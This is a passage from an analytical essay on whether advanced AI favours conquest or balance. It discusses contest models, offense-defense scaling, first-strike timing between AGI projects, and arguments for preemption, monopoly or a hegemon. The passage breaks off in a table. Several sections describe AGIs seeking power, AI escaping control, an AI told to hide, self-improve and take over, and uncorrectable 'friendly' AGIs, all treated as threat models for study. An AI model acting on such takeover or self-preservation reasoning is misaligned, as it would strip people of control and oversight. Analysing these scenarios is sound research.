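A simplified calculation shows why anarchy breaks down when decisiveness is high. Suppose both rivals always devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and they fight over everything in each round. Each round then raises the ratio of their resources to the power m. The table starts with one side 20 percent richer than the other.

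| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 18.5 |

When m is 0.5, the rivals become nearly equal. When m is 2, the richer side owns about 95 percent of everything after four rounds, and even a lead of 1 percent would grow to about 13 to 1 after eight rounds.

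In this version the dividing line is m = 1, but the distance from it matters too. With m at 1.1, a 20 percent lead would take 27 rounds to grow past 10 to 1, so the weaker side would have time to find allies or change its strategy.

Hirshleifer's contestants can choose how much to fight, but the simplified version leaves this choice out. If the richer side has 120 units of resources and spends 20 percent on fighting, it spends 24 units. A poorer rival with 100 units could spend 30 percent, or 30 units, and would then win the larger share. But it would have less left to live on, and a poor contestant may be unable to spend enough on fighting to stay in the contest while still meeting the survival minimum.

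Decisiveness differs from the offense-defense balance. Suppose each unit of the defender's effort counts three times as much as the attacker's, so an attacker needs three times the defender's effort for an even chance. Now interpret the shares in the equation as chances of winning:

| Attacker's effort compared with the defender's | Attacker's chance if m = 1 | Attacker's chance if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
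| 2 times | 40% | 2% |
| 4 times | 57% | 95% |

The defender has the same threefold advantage throughout the table. When decisiveness is high, this advantage protects the defender almost completely against an attacker who makes twice the defender's effort, but hardly at all against one who makes four times the effort. So even a defense-dominant world can end in conquest if one actor gathers enough resources and small differences decide the result.

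The value of m for a conflict fought with AI is unknown. It would be high if a slightly better system could disable a rival's computers before the rival responded, because the winner would take nearly everything. It would be lower if the loser still had hidden nuclear weapons or other forces that superior AI could not find. States with secure arsenals may therefore be able to tolerate a larger gap in AI capability than companies, which own few assets that a stronger rival could not disable.

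### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

AI might change the balance just by giving both sides more of an ability they already have, such as finding flaws in software. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to the balance as investment in a conflict grows. They built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favors offense at low levels and defense at high levels, a pattern they call "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

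This can happen in software. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find one of a program's many flaws. They have probably found different ones, so the attacker can get in through a flaw the defender doesn't know about. If each side instead finds nearly all the flaws, the defender will have repaired almost everything the attacker can find.

In an idealized example, a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × x × (1 − x).

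| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | more than 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | more than 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | more than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

More investment helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. But if a single flaw is enough for a disaster, the defender remains in serious danger until the search is almost complete.

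An early start helps the defender a great deal. If the defender can find 90 percent of 100 flaws while attackers can find only 10 percent, the expected number of flaws that attackers can use is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1. It would be 9 if both sides could find 90 percent. This is a reason to give defenders the best AI systems first, as Toner suggests in her proposal for an adaptation buffer.

The example leaves out that real defenders must also deliver their repairs, that programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, and that attackers can trick employees without using any software flaw. Other kinds of attack may not follow the same pattern. Finding a software flaw is closely connected to repairing it, but discovering that a virus could be made more deadly does not produce a vaccine. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that such effects may help people understand AI applications that essentially scale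 up existing abilities, but this would not apply to an AI system that invented a completely new method of attack.

### The size of the lead

Rivals rarely acquire a new capability at the same time. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model what happens when one rival has a head start, to find out whether one or several of the first AGIs will survive. Their AGIs seek power for themselves, but a head start has the same effect if an obedient AI serves an owner who wants to eliminate rivals.

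An attack, in their sense, permanently disempowers any opponent that has no defense ready. A completed defense stops every later attack. Let A be the time needed to plan and carry out an attack, D the time needed to prepare a defense, and L the leader's head start. The leader can attack at time A. The laggard begins L later, so its defense is ready at L + D. The leader's attack therefore succeeds if

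A < D + L

If the laggard attacks instead, its attack is ready at L + A and the leader's defense is ready at D. That attack succeeds if

A + L < D

The following cases assume that an attack takes six months.

| Defense time (D) | Lead (L) | Leader's attack ready / laggard's defense ready | Laggard's attack ready / leader's defense ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | Month 6 / month 5 | Month 7 / month 4 | Neither can win |
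| 4 months | 3 months | Month 6 / month 7 | Month 9 / month 4 | The leader can win |
| 8 months | 1 month | Month 6 / month 9 | Month 7 / month 8 | Whoever strikes first wins |

If defense takes eight months, the leader can always strike first. The laggard wins only if the leader has not attacked by month 7. A leader that knows this has a strong reason to attack in month 6, even if it would prefer peace.

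The two conditions imply that neither side can win if D is less than A − L. So if D is less than A, everyone is safe as long as the lead stays shorter than A − D. If the lead is as long as the attack time, even an instant defense would come too late. If D is greater than A, no lead makes everyone safe. Either side can destroy the other when the lead is short, and only the leader can when it is long.

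A long lead thus protects the leader from latecomers but exposes the latecomers to the leader, which is awkward for anyone who wants the most responsible developers to stay well ahead. Suppose a defense takes eight months to build and an attack takes six. If the leader starts three months early, its defense is ready in month 8, before the laggard's attack in month 9. But the leader's own attack is ready in month 6, and the laggard has no defense until month 11. Everyone else then depends on the leader's restraint, which is close to having a hegemon.

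Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively consider it fairly likely that the defense time is longer than the attack time, and also fairly likely that the lead is longer than the attack time. Either condition would let the leader win. Their evidence on attack and defense comes mainly from cybersecurity research, which suggests that offense has the advantage when investment is low. They acknowledge that heavier investment may favor defense, so their estimate could be too pessimistic for rivals with large budgets.

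The chance of a single winner depends heavily on how long the lead lasts and how long attack and defense take. In one of the paper's examples, the lead probably lasts months while attack and defense take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. In another, the average lead is 15 units of time, an attack takes about 30 and a defense about 3, and the chance is about 0.3 percent. Both sets of numbers are illustrations of the model, not forecasts.

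In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the speed of AI progress does not matter, because they assume that each AGI takes the same time to become able to act, so that time cancels out. But Bostrom argues that accelerating progress lets a leader pull further ahead, and Buterin makes a similar point about faster-than-exponential growth. They disagree because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that a completed defense always works, however strong the attacker has become. If a stronger attacker could overwhelm an existing defense, relative strength and decisiveness would both matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest extending the model in this way in future work.

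### Why a rival that could win might hold back

Being able to win is not always a reason to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend their model to AGIs that compare the expected value of attacking with that of pursuing other goals. If p is the chance of victory, an AGI attacks when

p × (value of victory) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking

If an attacker values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of victory is above 60 percent. If failure does little harm and is valued at 50, the chance only has to be above 20 percent. Anything that makes failure worse, such as retaliation or the loss of trade, therefore raises the chance of victory an attacker needs. The paper nevertheless predicts that most attackers will attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

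Uncertainty about who is ahead also encourages restraint. A laggard that prepares an attack instead of a defense risks destruction before it can act. If neither side knows whether it is the leader, both face this risk, and defense becomes more attractive. Secrecy about capabilities might therefore have a benefit, contrary to the common view among political scientists that rivals can avoid war more easily when each knows how strong the other is. That view assumes that rivals can bargain, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AGIs cannot. They think AGIs would have reasons to lie about their strength, and that a leader could break a promise and attack after the laggard had made concessions. If trade were valuable enough to keep the leader to an agreement, both might survive.

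### Whether more rivals make the world safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a larger number of rivals to favor defense. An AGI that wants to rule alone must defeat all the others and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 90 percent chance against each of ten opponents and the results were independent, its chance of defeating all ten would be 35 percent. It would also face more potential attackers, which gives it another reason to spend its time on defense.

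*The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about competition within a society. In its model, family lines or social groups accumulate power over generations, and power raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources. Closely matched groups push one another to accumulate more, which can keep them equal, but a group that falls far behind becomes discouraged and invests less. Beyond a certain number of competitors, equality is no longer stable, and power ends up with a dictator or a small oligarchy unless something restrains the competition.

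The models differ in how long a successful defense lasts. In *The Polarity Problem*, a completed defense works forever, so an actor that survives the first confrontation is safe. In Papazyan's model, competitors must keep investing because their power wears away and conflicts recur. A multipolar AI world would probably involve recurring conflict too, since each new generation of AI could bring new methods of attack. But Papazyan models groups within one society, and states with armies and borders may be harder to discourage.

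Neither result supports increasing the number of AI owners without limit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that more AGI projects would make it harder to detect and disable dangerous systems. In the formula for yearly risk, extra rivals might make conquest less likely while increasing N, the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe.

### Attackers who want no gain

Jervis's states want security or territory, Hirshleifer's contestants want resources, and the AGIs in *The Polarity Problem* want to survive and pursue their goals. All of them lose something if they are destroyed. But people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not care about being preempted, losing trade or failing to hold what they win by attacking.

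Low decisiveness helps keep rivalry among states stable, but it might make a weak attacker more dangerous. Suppose a small group can put in only a millionth of the defenders' effort. If the equation for decisiveness applied to its chance of success, the group would succeed about one time in a thousand when m is 0.5, and about one time in a trillion when m is 2. A one-in-a-thousand chance would not tempt a government that wanted to conquer its neighbor, but if thousands of groups tried repeatedly, one would succeed sooner or later.

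The equation is only a rough guide here, because economists designed it for contests over resources. It may understate the danger from someone who only wants to destroy. Conquerors have to defeat the defenders and then keep control, but a person who releases a contagious virus needs to succeed only once and can die in the attempt. But defenders can sometimes block a particular kind of attack completely, and a group with few resources may be unable to get around that defense.

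## The argument that only a dominant power can prevent catastrophe

If many actors have powerful AI and a determined attacker needs only one success, defenders have to stop every attempt. Some writers conclude that this is impossible, and that someone must keep the most powerful systems away from nearly everyone. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) examined the main alternative, using obedient AI to defend against hostile AI. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, replied that such defenses would provide only months or years of protection once AI far exceeds human ability. He thinks probably only nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover would work in the long run.

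The full argument runs as follows:

1. Developers learn to build powerful AI that obeys its owners.
2. The first owner does not use it to stop everyone else from building the same thing.
3. The number of owners grows.
4. One of them orders a secret build-up and strikes first.
5. Cautious, law-abiding defenders fail to stop the strike. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued this about AI that has escaped human control, and otto.barten and Martin raised a similar worry about hostile AI in general.
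6. A power strong enough to stop all other owners must therefore act before the number grows.

The scenario in the first four steps comes from LessWrong, where other contributors have since defended monopoly as the remedy.

### How obedient AI could lead to a first strike

People who run AI projects usually prefer their own values to an average of everyone's, so they have a reason to want AI that obeys them. Such AI is probably also easier to build than AI that works for everyone's good, and its developers can correct their mistakes by telling it to stop.

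The first owner could prevent the rest of the scenario with a pivotal act. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI that pursues its own aims. He thinks nobody can defeat a hostile superintelligence once it is running, so someone has to prevent people from switching one on. A common example is using a swarm of microscopic machines to melt the specialized chips in everyone else's data centers.

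If AI improves gradually, however, the first obedient system will have no such weapon. Its owner would have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage them and monitor the world for new projects. The attempt might fail, or a nuclear power might treat it as an act of war. A company that tried this would probably break the law, and its executives might think other companies' projects are none of their business. A government might be bolder, but its rivals would also be more likely to retaliate.

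So the first owner waits and others catch up. Eventually, one of them tells an AI system to hide, make itself more intelligent and take over. Better network security would not prevent this if the system no longer depended on the network. With good enough robots, it could build a factory that makes more factories, underground or even away from Earth. It could use their output to improve itself and to develop weapons nobody has prepared for, from drones that kill rival owners to faked messages that trick nuclear powers into attacking each other.

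Whether hidden factories could overtake the rest of the world depends on how fast everyone else's factories grow. Suppose the hidden ones start with a millionth of the world's industrial capacity and double every month, while the rest of the world doubles its capacity once a year. They would catch up in about 22 months. But if other owners also let their factories double every month, the hidden ones would never catch up. A secret build-up would also need energy and raw materials, and it would produce heat that others could look for. It works best if defenders grow slowly out of caution, or if the attacker can win with far fewer resources than the defenders have.

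Proponents compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. In this dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all betrayed. With no second round, nobody can punish a betrayal. The comparison fits AI owners who would rather rule the world than share it. An owner who prefers peace and would attack only out of fear faces something closer to Jervis's security dilemma, and good evidence that others are not preparing to attack could persuade that owner to wait.

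### The conditions that make preemption necessary

The case for preemption does not depend on hidden factories. Discussions on LessWrong have identified more general conditions under which waiting would be fatal. At least one way of attacking must satisfy both of these:

- Attack is much easier than defense, or a small advantage in intelligence outweighs a large disadvantage in resources.
- An attacker can develop and use the weapon cheaply or without being noticed.

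A battle between two fleets of drones shows what it would mean for intelligence to outweigh resources. Suppose one fleet's AI system has a "smartness" of 100 and the other's has 150. If fighting strength is the number of drones times smartness, the less intelligent side needs 1.5 times as many drones to make the fight even. If smartness is instead raised to the tenth power, that side needs about 58 times as many (1.5 to the tenth power). Many ordinary AI systems could defeat a slightly better one in the first case, but probably not in the second, where their owners would have to stop the better system before anyone built it.

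The cost and visibility of a weapon matter because they determine whether a ban could work:

| | **Cheap or easy to hide** | **Expensive and conspicuous** |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easier, or a small lead in intelligence decides** | Preemption may be the only protection | Governments can try to enforce a ban |
| **Defense is easier and resources decide** | Defenders can usually cope | Defenders can usually cope |

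Nuclear weapons belong in the upper right because they depend on scarce enriched uranium and there is little defense against them except the threat of retaliation. The standard example for the upper left is a weapon made with molecular machinery for a few hundred dollars, although nobody has built one.

If no weapon belongs in the upper left, many obedient AI systems could together defeat even the strongest attacker. They could also agree to punish anyone who attacks, and each would have reason to support the agreement because it could not expect to overthrow the others. This depends on the strongest system not being too far ahead and on the defenders not colluding with the attacker.

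Proponents of preemption doubt that this fortunate situation could last. For example, armored knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. If new generations of AI arrive within months of each other and each quickly produces new technology, defenders may have to counter new weapons several times in a few years. A ban on specific weapons would then require governments to predict what the next generation could invent. Proponents add that a world capable of enforcing such bans could instead ban the AI systems that invent the weapons.

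### Why one weak point might be enough

Attackers can choose where to attack, so strong defenses in most places may not help much. otto.barten and Martin consider a "Swiss cheese" defense, in which layers cover each other's holes, the most promising approach. They argue that it fails if an attacker can go around all the layers. Their *single domain theorem* is that the whole defense fails if offense can win in even one domain where victory is enough for a takeover. A domain is an area of conflict, such as hacking, manipulating people or creating pathogens.

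Knowing which method is most likely to work can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has five possible methods, four with a 0.1 percent chance of success and one with a 20 percent chance. An attacker who picks at random succeeds about 4 percent of the time, while one who knows which method is best succeeds 20 percent of the time. Improving the defenses against the other four methods would hardly help against the second attacker.

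The theorem restates what "sufficient for takeover" means, so it cannot show that any such domain exists. An attacker who shuts down a country's power grid has won in one domain but still has to deal with the country's army, police and allies. The analysis suggests that creating an extremely deadly biological weapon might be sufficient. Such a weapon could kill most of humanity without giving the attacker control of anything, so it is sufficient for a catastrophe but perhaps not for a takeover.

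otto.barten and Martin also give a rough assessment of the present balance. They rate biology as strongly offense-dominant and cyberattack as moderately so. For physical attack the answer depends on the circumstances, and for large-scale propaganda they are unsure. They describe these ratings as speculative, and they conclude that the overall balance remains uncertain. In reply to a comment, otto.barten recommended planning for both possibilities because there is no consensus about whether offense or defense would win.

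### Defenders who must obey the law

Defensive AI that does what its owner wants will usually have to stay within the law, because its owner is liable for what it does. An attacker can copy an AI system onto hacked servers and use stolen money to hire helpers. otto.barten and Martin compare five kinds of organization that might operate a defensive system:

| Operator | What it could do | Main limits |
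|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few legal powers outside those systems |
| Police force | Investigate and stop criminals | Must generally wait for a crime, and can act only on its own territory |
| Army | Act against foreign enemies | Must obey the laws of war, and might start a wider conflict |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Other states may retaliate if they find out |
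| AI system that runs or closely advises a government | Do whatever the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate that voters would not give |

If the owner of an AI system could gain control of the world without breaking any law, for example by persuading people to hand over power, the police would have no grounds to intervene. The owner would not agree to stop the system either, since it would be doing what the owner wanted. A state could pass broader laws, but those might threaten citizens' freedom.

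These limits are less serious for an attack meant to kill large numbers of people. Governments can make it a crime to prepare such an attack, as many already have for biological weapons, so the police don't have to wait until someone releases a virus. Lawful defenders also have advantages over attackers, including money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. The legal problem is greatest when a foreign government protects the attacker. Stopping the attacker then requires authority to act across borders, which either a hegemon or several cooperating states might have.

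Byrnes is more pessimistic about defenders, although his subject is AGI that escapes human control. He argues that good AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to give them the necessary freedom, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he considers are all extreme:

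- forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI;
- relying on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct or shut down;
- building a huge defense system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe.

He thinks that people are unlikely to carry out any of these measures, partly because responsible actors would hesitate to use AGI aggressively.

Some of this applies equally to misuse. A virus is just as hard to stop whether an AI system released it for its own reasons or because a terrorist told it to, and a responsible owner would be just as reluctant to sabotage other people's computers. Trust would be less of a problem if AI reliably obeyed, though people might still distrust whoever gave the orders. A world of obedient AI excludes the option of friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct, because they would not be intent-aligned.

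Defenders also have options against misuse that they would lack against escaped AI. An obedient system has an owner, whom the police may be able to find and arrest. Most owners also want to survive. An AI system that did not need humans might be willing to start a nuclear war, but a dictator who hoped to rule the world would usually avoid one. The exceptions are the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, to whom Byrnes's pessimism about defense applies almost unchanged.

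### The case for a monopoly

*AI and Cheap Weapons* gives two reasons to keep powerful AI from spreading. First, AI systems that specialize in biology or robotics could help people cheaply make extremely destructive weapons, such as swarms of autonomous drones or *mirror life* (organisms made of mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which immune systems might not recognize). Second, whoever commanded a superintelligence would have a dominant strategic advantage over everyone without one.

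If a specialized AI system is enough to make a cheap weapon, a monopoly on superintelligence does not by itself prevent an attack. The monopolist would also have to find and restrict the specialized systems, which are likely to be smaller and easier to copy than a superintelligence.

In a LessWrong discussion about whether concentrated power would be bad if such weapons existed, the proponent of monopoly argues largely from cost. Releasing two pandemics at once is much cheaper than being ready for several. A country can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on intercepting missiles, and its enemy can respond with faster missiles, more missiles or a bomb in a shipping container. The proponent concludes that defense spending must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while attackers can spend everything on whatever the defenders have neglected.

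The comparison with missiles raises a reasonable concern, but the discussion includes no calculation to support exponential growth in the cost of defense. If every threat needed a separate defense of equal cost, defending against ten times as many threats would cost ten times as much. A defense that worked against many threats, such as clean indoor air, would make the increase smaller.

A better argument for monopoly is that nobody can recall a model once many people have copies of it. If experts wrongly predict that defenses will work, it will be too late to restrict the model. Even after good defenses have been designed, someone has to install them everywhere before the model is safe to release, and only a few actors would have it in the meantime.

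The proponent argues that two alternatives, deterrence and control of materials, are inadequate. Deterrence becomes less reliable as the number of armed actors grows, because one of them may be irrational or may misjudge the others. Controlling materials might work against some weapons. But if preventing mirror life meant checking every laboratory and every order of supplies, a government with that much power could use it to restrict AI instead.

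The expected monopolist in this discussion is a partnership between the United States and China. Both governments would take over their leading AI companies, then use their lead, perhaps including control of the chip supply, to prevent anyone else from building an unrestricted superintelligence. Ordinary people could still use AI, for example to develop medicines, through systems that refuse to help with weapons. Since a small group would enforce this monopoly together, an argument for monopoly does not have to be an argument for a single hegemon.

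The proponent also thinks such a monopoly might be tolerable. If superintelligence made goods and labor very cheap, a few mildly generous rulers could give everyone an excellent standard of living while giving up little of their own wealth. Other rulers might be unable to stop them, because the generous ones would also have weapons and could threaten to retaliate.

A critic answered that North Korea's nuclear weapons protect a brutal government from foreigners but do nothing for its citizens, who cannot threaten their rulers in a comparable way. The proponent accepted that he had given too little weight to powerful people who want others to suffer. He still thought North Korea was a reason to prevent dangerous weapons from spreading, and suggested giving more people political control over a few AI systems, perhaps through an elected legislature. That proposal would require rulers to share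 control when nobody could force them to.

### If a first strike is easy, why is a pivotal act hard?

One commenter pointed out an apparent contradiction in the scenario where AI spreads. The scenario assumes that the first owner probably cannot carry out a pivotal act, but also that whoever attacks first will probably win. An attack that defeats everyone else should also be able to stop them from building new AI, which would make it a pivotal act. If the attack cannot stop them, the attacker's victory will not last, because someone can build a stronger system and fight back.

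The reply was that a successful act might be possible but difficult, and that without a sudden leap in ability it would probably also be bloody. Responsible owners would delay while the weapons became more dangerous, and the worst owner might be the one who finally acted.

This answers part of the objection. The first owner's system may be too weak to defeat anyone at the start, and a few years later many owners may have systems that could. But if the leader stays even slightly ahead, it will normally be the first able to attack successfully. The scenario then depends more on the leader's willingness to attack than on its ability. It becomes more plausible as the number of owners grows, because the least scrupulous owner then decides whether anyone attacks first.

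The objection also applies mainly to attackers who want to rule. They must defeat everyone and then prevent new challengers from appearing, as a pivotal act requires. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible only has to release something that defenders cannot contain. A first strike could therefore be easy for such a group even if a pivotal act were nearly impossible, and there is no contradiction in claiming both.

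Another commenter pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. If an attack was likely to end in disaster and a cooperative plan would leave everyone better off, each owner's AI system should be able to predict this and tell its owner. Good advice might prevent wars that start from fear or miscalculation. It would not change the mind of someone who wanted the disaster, and it might encourage an owner who could win.

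### Whether attackers who can choose their method usually win

Attackers have always been able to choose where and how to attack, yet many fail. Russia had a much larger army than Ukraine and many ways to attack it, but it could not conquer the country quickly. If this freedom to choose were as valuable as the single domain theorem implies, large states would conquer their neighbors far more easily.

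An advantage in one kind of fighting may not decide a war. German submarines in the First World War did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the Atlantic, and for a while merchant ships had no good protection. The Allies then organized convoys, and Germany lost the war. Similarly, an AI system that could break into any computer might cause great harm without giving its owner control of the world.

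Attackers also limit themselves, because they usually want something that total destruction would ruin. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy Ukraine, but it wanted to control the country and its people. This is reassuring about governments and about owners who want to rule, but not about the apocalyptic residual.

Historical examples may also make conflict look more balanced than it is, because long struggles between well-matched enemies are easier to recall. When one side is certain to win, the other often gives in without a fight or loses so quickly that few people remember the war. A temporary advantage can also be enough for conquest. Powerful states have conquered many weaker ones during periods when they had better weapons, even if Maxwell Tabarrok is right that the offense-defense balance rarely changes in the long run.

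Critics on LessWrong doubt that most technologies favor attackers as strongly as the scenario assumes. One thought that biotechnology came closest and was much less convinced about other fields. Another expected that a handful of people could never defeat the strongest powers, because biological weapons act slowly and drones can stop other drones. Supporters of monopoly answer that a group could secretly develop several pathogens and release them together, so defenders would need a different vaccine for each.

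The disagreement is partly about whether defeat means a small group taking over the world or causing a catastrophe. A slow pandemic might kill a large part of the population and still leave the strongest governments in power, so someone who is reasonably optimistic about preventing a takeover has more reason to worry about a catastrophe.

### What the conclusion needs

The argument for a dominant power is valid only if all of the following are true:

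- At least one attack that many AI owners could carry out would cause a catastrophe, and defenders cannot reliably stop it in time.
- Controls on materials and equipment would not stop it either, because the weapon is too cheap or too easy to hide.
- At least one owner would use the weapon despite the threat of punishment or retaliation.
- Restricting AI would prevent the attack, and someone could enforce the restriction before access spreads too far.
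- Only a dominant power could enforce it.

The first three premises describe the danger, and they are most plausible for biological attacks. They are much weaker for attempts at conquest, because a would-be conqueror can usually be deterred and must win on several fronts.

The argument assumes that a weapon can be hidden and that a restriction on AI can be enforced, but these premises are in tension. A government that cannot find a secret weapons laboratory may not be able to find a secret AI project either. Supporters can answer that the chips needed for training are easier to find than a small laboratory, but finding chips does not help against a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. So the restriction has to begin before the dangerous model spreads, and it has to become stricter as training gets cheaper.

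The argument's least supported claim is that only a dominant power could enforce the restriction. Even some advocates of a pivotal act accept that a coalition of states could carry it out, and Herd's comment does not specify who would enforce nonproliferation. The danger may justify controls on every owner, but it doesn't follow that one owner must impose them. Proponents would also have to show that a coalition would be too slow, too divided or too likely to cheat.

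The premises also don't establish how long the restriction must last. If the danger comes from a delay between a new weapon and its defense, a temporary restriction is enough. Governments could keep a model from spreading for two years, for instance, while they installed air filters and secured important computers. If every new generation of AI brings another weapon that nobody can stop, the restriction may have to continue for as long as AI improves.

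Suppose each generation has a 10 percent chance of producing such a weapon. The chance that at least one of the first ten does so is 65 percent, and it keeps rising toward certainty as more generations follow. But if better defenses halve the chance with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 and so on, the total never exceeds about 19 percent. A restriction that lasted through the first three generations would then leave a risk of about 2.5 percent, provided defenses improved as quickly while it was in force. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the case for a permanent restriction also has to assume that defenses will never permanently catch up.

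Some people who fear a first strike hope for a temporary arrangement of this kind. They think a handful of governments with obedient superintelligences could survive, but only for a while. These governments would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI projects, share the benefits of their own systems to win other countries' support, and enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then use their systems to work out how to build an AI that cares about everyone's interests, and hand power to it before a ruthless person could seize control. If that AI had final authority over the world, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and power would remain concentrated after the governments gave up theirs.

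## Whether a group of powers can do a hegemon's work

Keeping the means of mass killing out of dangerous hands would protect people in every country, including countries that did nothing to help. Economists call such a benefit a *public good*. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have argued about whether states can provide public goods without a dominant power among them. The claim that only a hegemon could restrict dangerous AI is a new case of that dispute.

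### Why one large state might pay for everyone

According to *hegemonic stability theory*, international order depends on a dominant state. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) traces the theory to the cases of late-Victorian Britain and the mid-twentieth-century United States. Each was unusually dominant at a time when countries traded and exchanged currencies unusually freely. The economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the Great Depression on the lack of a leading country willing to lend in a crisis. He concluded in 1973 that the world economy needs exactly one country to stabilize it.

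Keohane (1982) explains in *The demand for international regimes* that an actor that is large relative to the group has more reason than a small one to provide a shared benefit and to organize others to provide it. Suppose a worldwide system for detecting new diseases costs $12 billion a year and prevents $50 billion in damage, which would otherwise fall on countries in proportion to their wealth. A state with 40 percent of the world's wealth avoids $20 billion of that damage, so it gains even if it pays the full cost. If ten equal states share the world's wealth, each avoids only $5 billion, and none of them will pay for the system alone.

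The political scientist Robert Gilpin took a darker view, arguing in 1981 that dominant powers build international institutions to serve their own interests. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) accordingly separates a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. Roughly, a benevolent hegemon pays for the public good itself, and a coercive hegemon makes others contribute. A rich state could pay for disease detection out of self-interest, but closing a dangerous laboratory in another country takes coercion. The case for a hegemon against misuse therefore depends mostly on the coercive strand.

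### How states might cooperate without a hegemon

Snidal replies that the theory works only if states cannot act collectively, and that they often can. In his simple models, a hegemon's decline may leave states better off as a group and distribute the benefits more fairly.

The disease-detection example shows how a small group could replace the hegemon. If three of the ten equal states split the $12 billion, each pays $4 billion and avoids $5 billion in damage. None of the three has a reason to leave, because if one did, the other two would have to pay $6 billion each for a benefit of $5 billion. They would stop paying, and the state that left would lose $5 billion to save $4 billion. The difficulty is in forming the group. The other seven states get the benefit free, and every state would rather be one of the seven, so negotiations over who pays could take years.

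Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that the international institutions a hegemon creates can keep helping states adjust their policies to one another after the hegemon has declined. Because states deal with each other repeatedly, a government that cheats can expect others to stop cooperating with it.

Suppose a government that cheats gains 3 units of benefit this year and loses 1 unit in every later year. If it values each year's benefits at 80 percent of the previous year's, the future losses add up to 4 units, and it complies. If it values them at 70 percent, the losses add up to about 2.3 units, and it cheats. Inspectors who catch the cheater halfway through the year would cut its gain to 1.5 units, and then even the less patient government would comply. Stone and colleagues model institutions in much the same way, as investments that speed up events so that states notice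 violations, settle disputes and organize sanctions sooner.

Keohane's mechanism fails if a government expects a secret AI project to make it unbeatable, because that government does not have to worry about losing its partners' cooperation later. So an agreement on AI needs inspectors who can find a violation, and members who can respond, before the violator becomes too strong to stop. If a secret project needs twelve months to reach that point and inspectors notice it after three, members have nine months to respond. If better AI shortens the project to four months and detection still takes three, they have one month.

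### What the historical record supports

Stone and colleagues consider hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited" and report that tests of it on international trade have had mixed results. Researchers also disagree about whether a dominant power makes major wars less likely, although some quantitative studies support the idea. Nineteenth-century Britain, one of the theory's two main cases, is doubtful too. Keohane noted in 1982 that researchers had begun to question whether it had been a hegemon in any meaningful sense.

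The record of international trade agreements supports Keohane more. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced in 1995, had no power to enforce its rules. Stone and colleagues say it still helped countries cooperate by making clear what each could expect of the others. But the United States was very powerful throughout this period, so GATT does not show that an agreement can work without a leading state.

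In their own model, the largest state chooses how much to demand of the others, who then decide whether to contribute. When that state is very large, it builds institutions and gathers a few states that contribute a lot. As its hegemony weakens, more states tend to join, but each contributes less.

None of this history tests the kind of agreement that a dangerous AI capability might require. Trade can continue when a few countries cheat, but an agreement to keep anyone from obtaining an unstoppable pathogen could fail completely the first time someone broke it.

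### Which defenses one state can undo

Whether one uncooperative state matters depends on how countries' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) points out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had usually assumed that the total supply of a public good is the sum of what each person provides. Under a *weakest-link* rule, the total is instead the smallest amount anyone provides, and under a *best-shot* rule it is the largest. The economist Scott Barrett applies similar categories to states in *Why cooperate?*, where he calls the categories aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts.

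A review of *Why Cooperate?* gives satellite navigation as an example of a single best effort, because one country can build a system that people everywhere use. The review also notes that limiting climate change does not require the cooperation of Monaco or Montenegro, whose emissions are too small to matter much. Defense against misuse includes goods of all three kinds.

Imagine ten states that agree to defend themselves against engineered diseases, and suppose that one of them does nothing:

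| Part of the defense | How efforts combine | With all ten states | With nine states | What the nine can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a vaccine | Best shot | The best design is 90% effective | Still 90%, unless the missing state had the best laboratory | Share the design |
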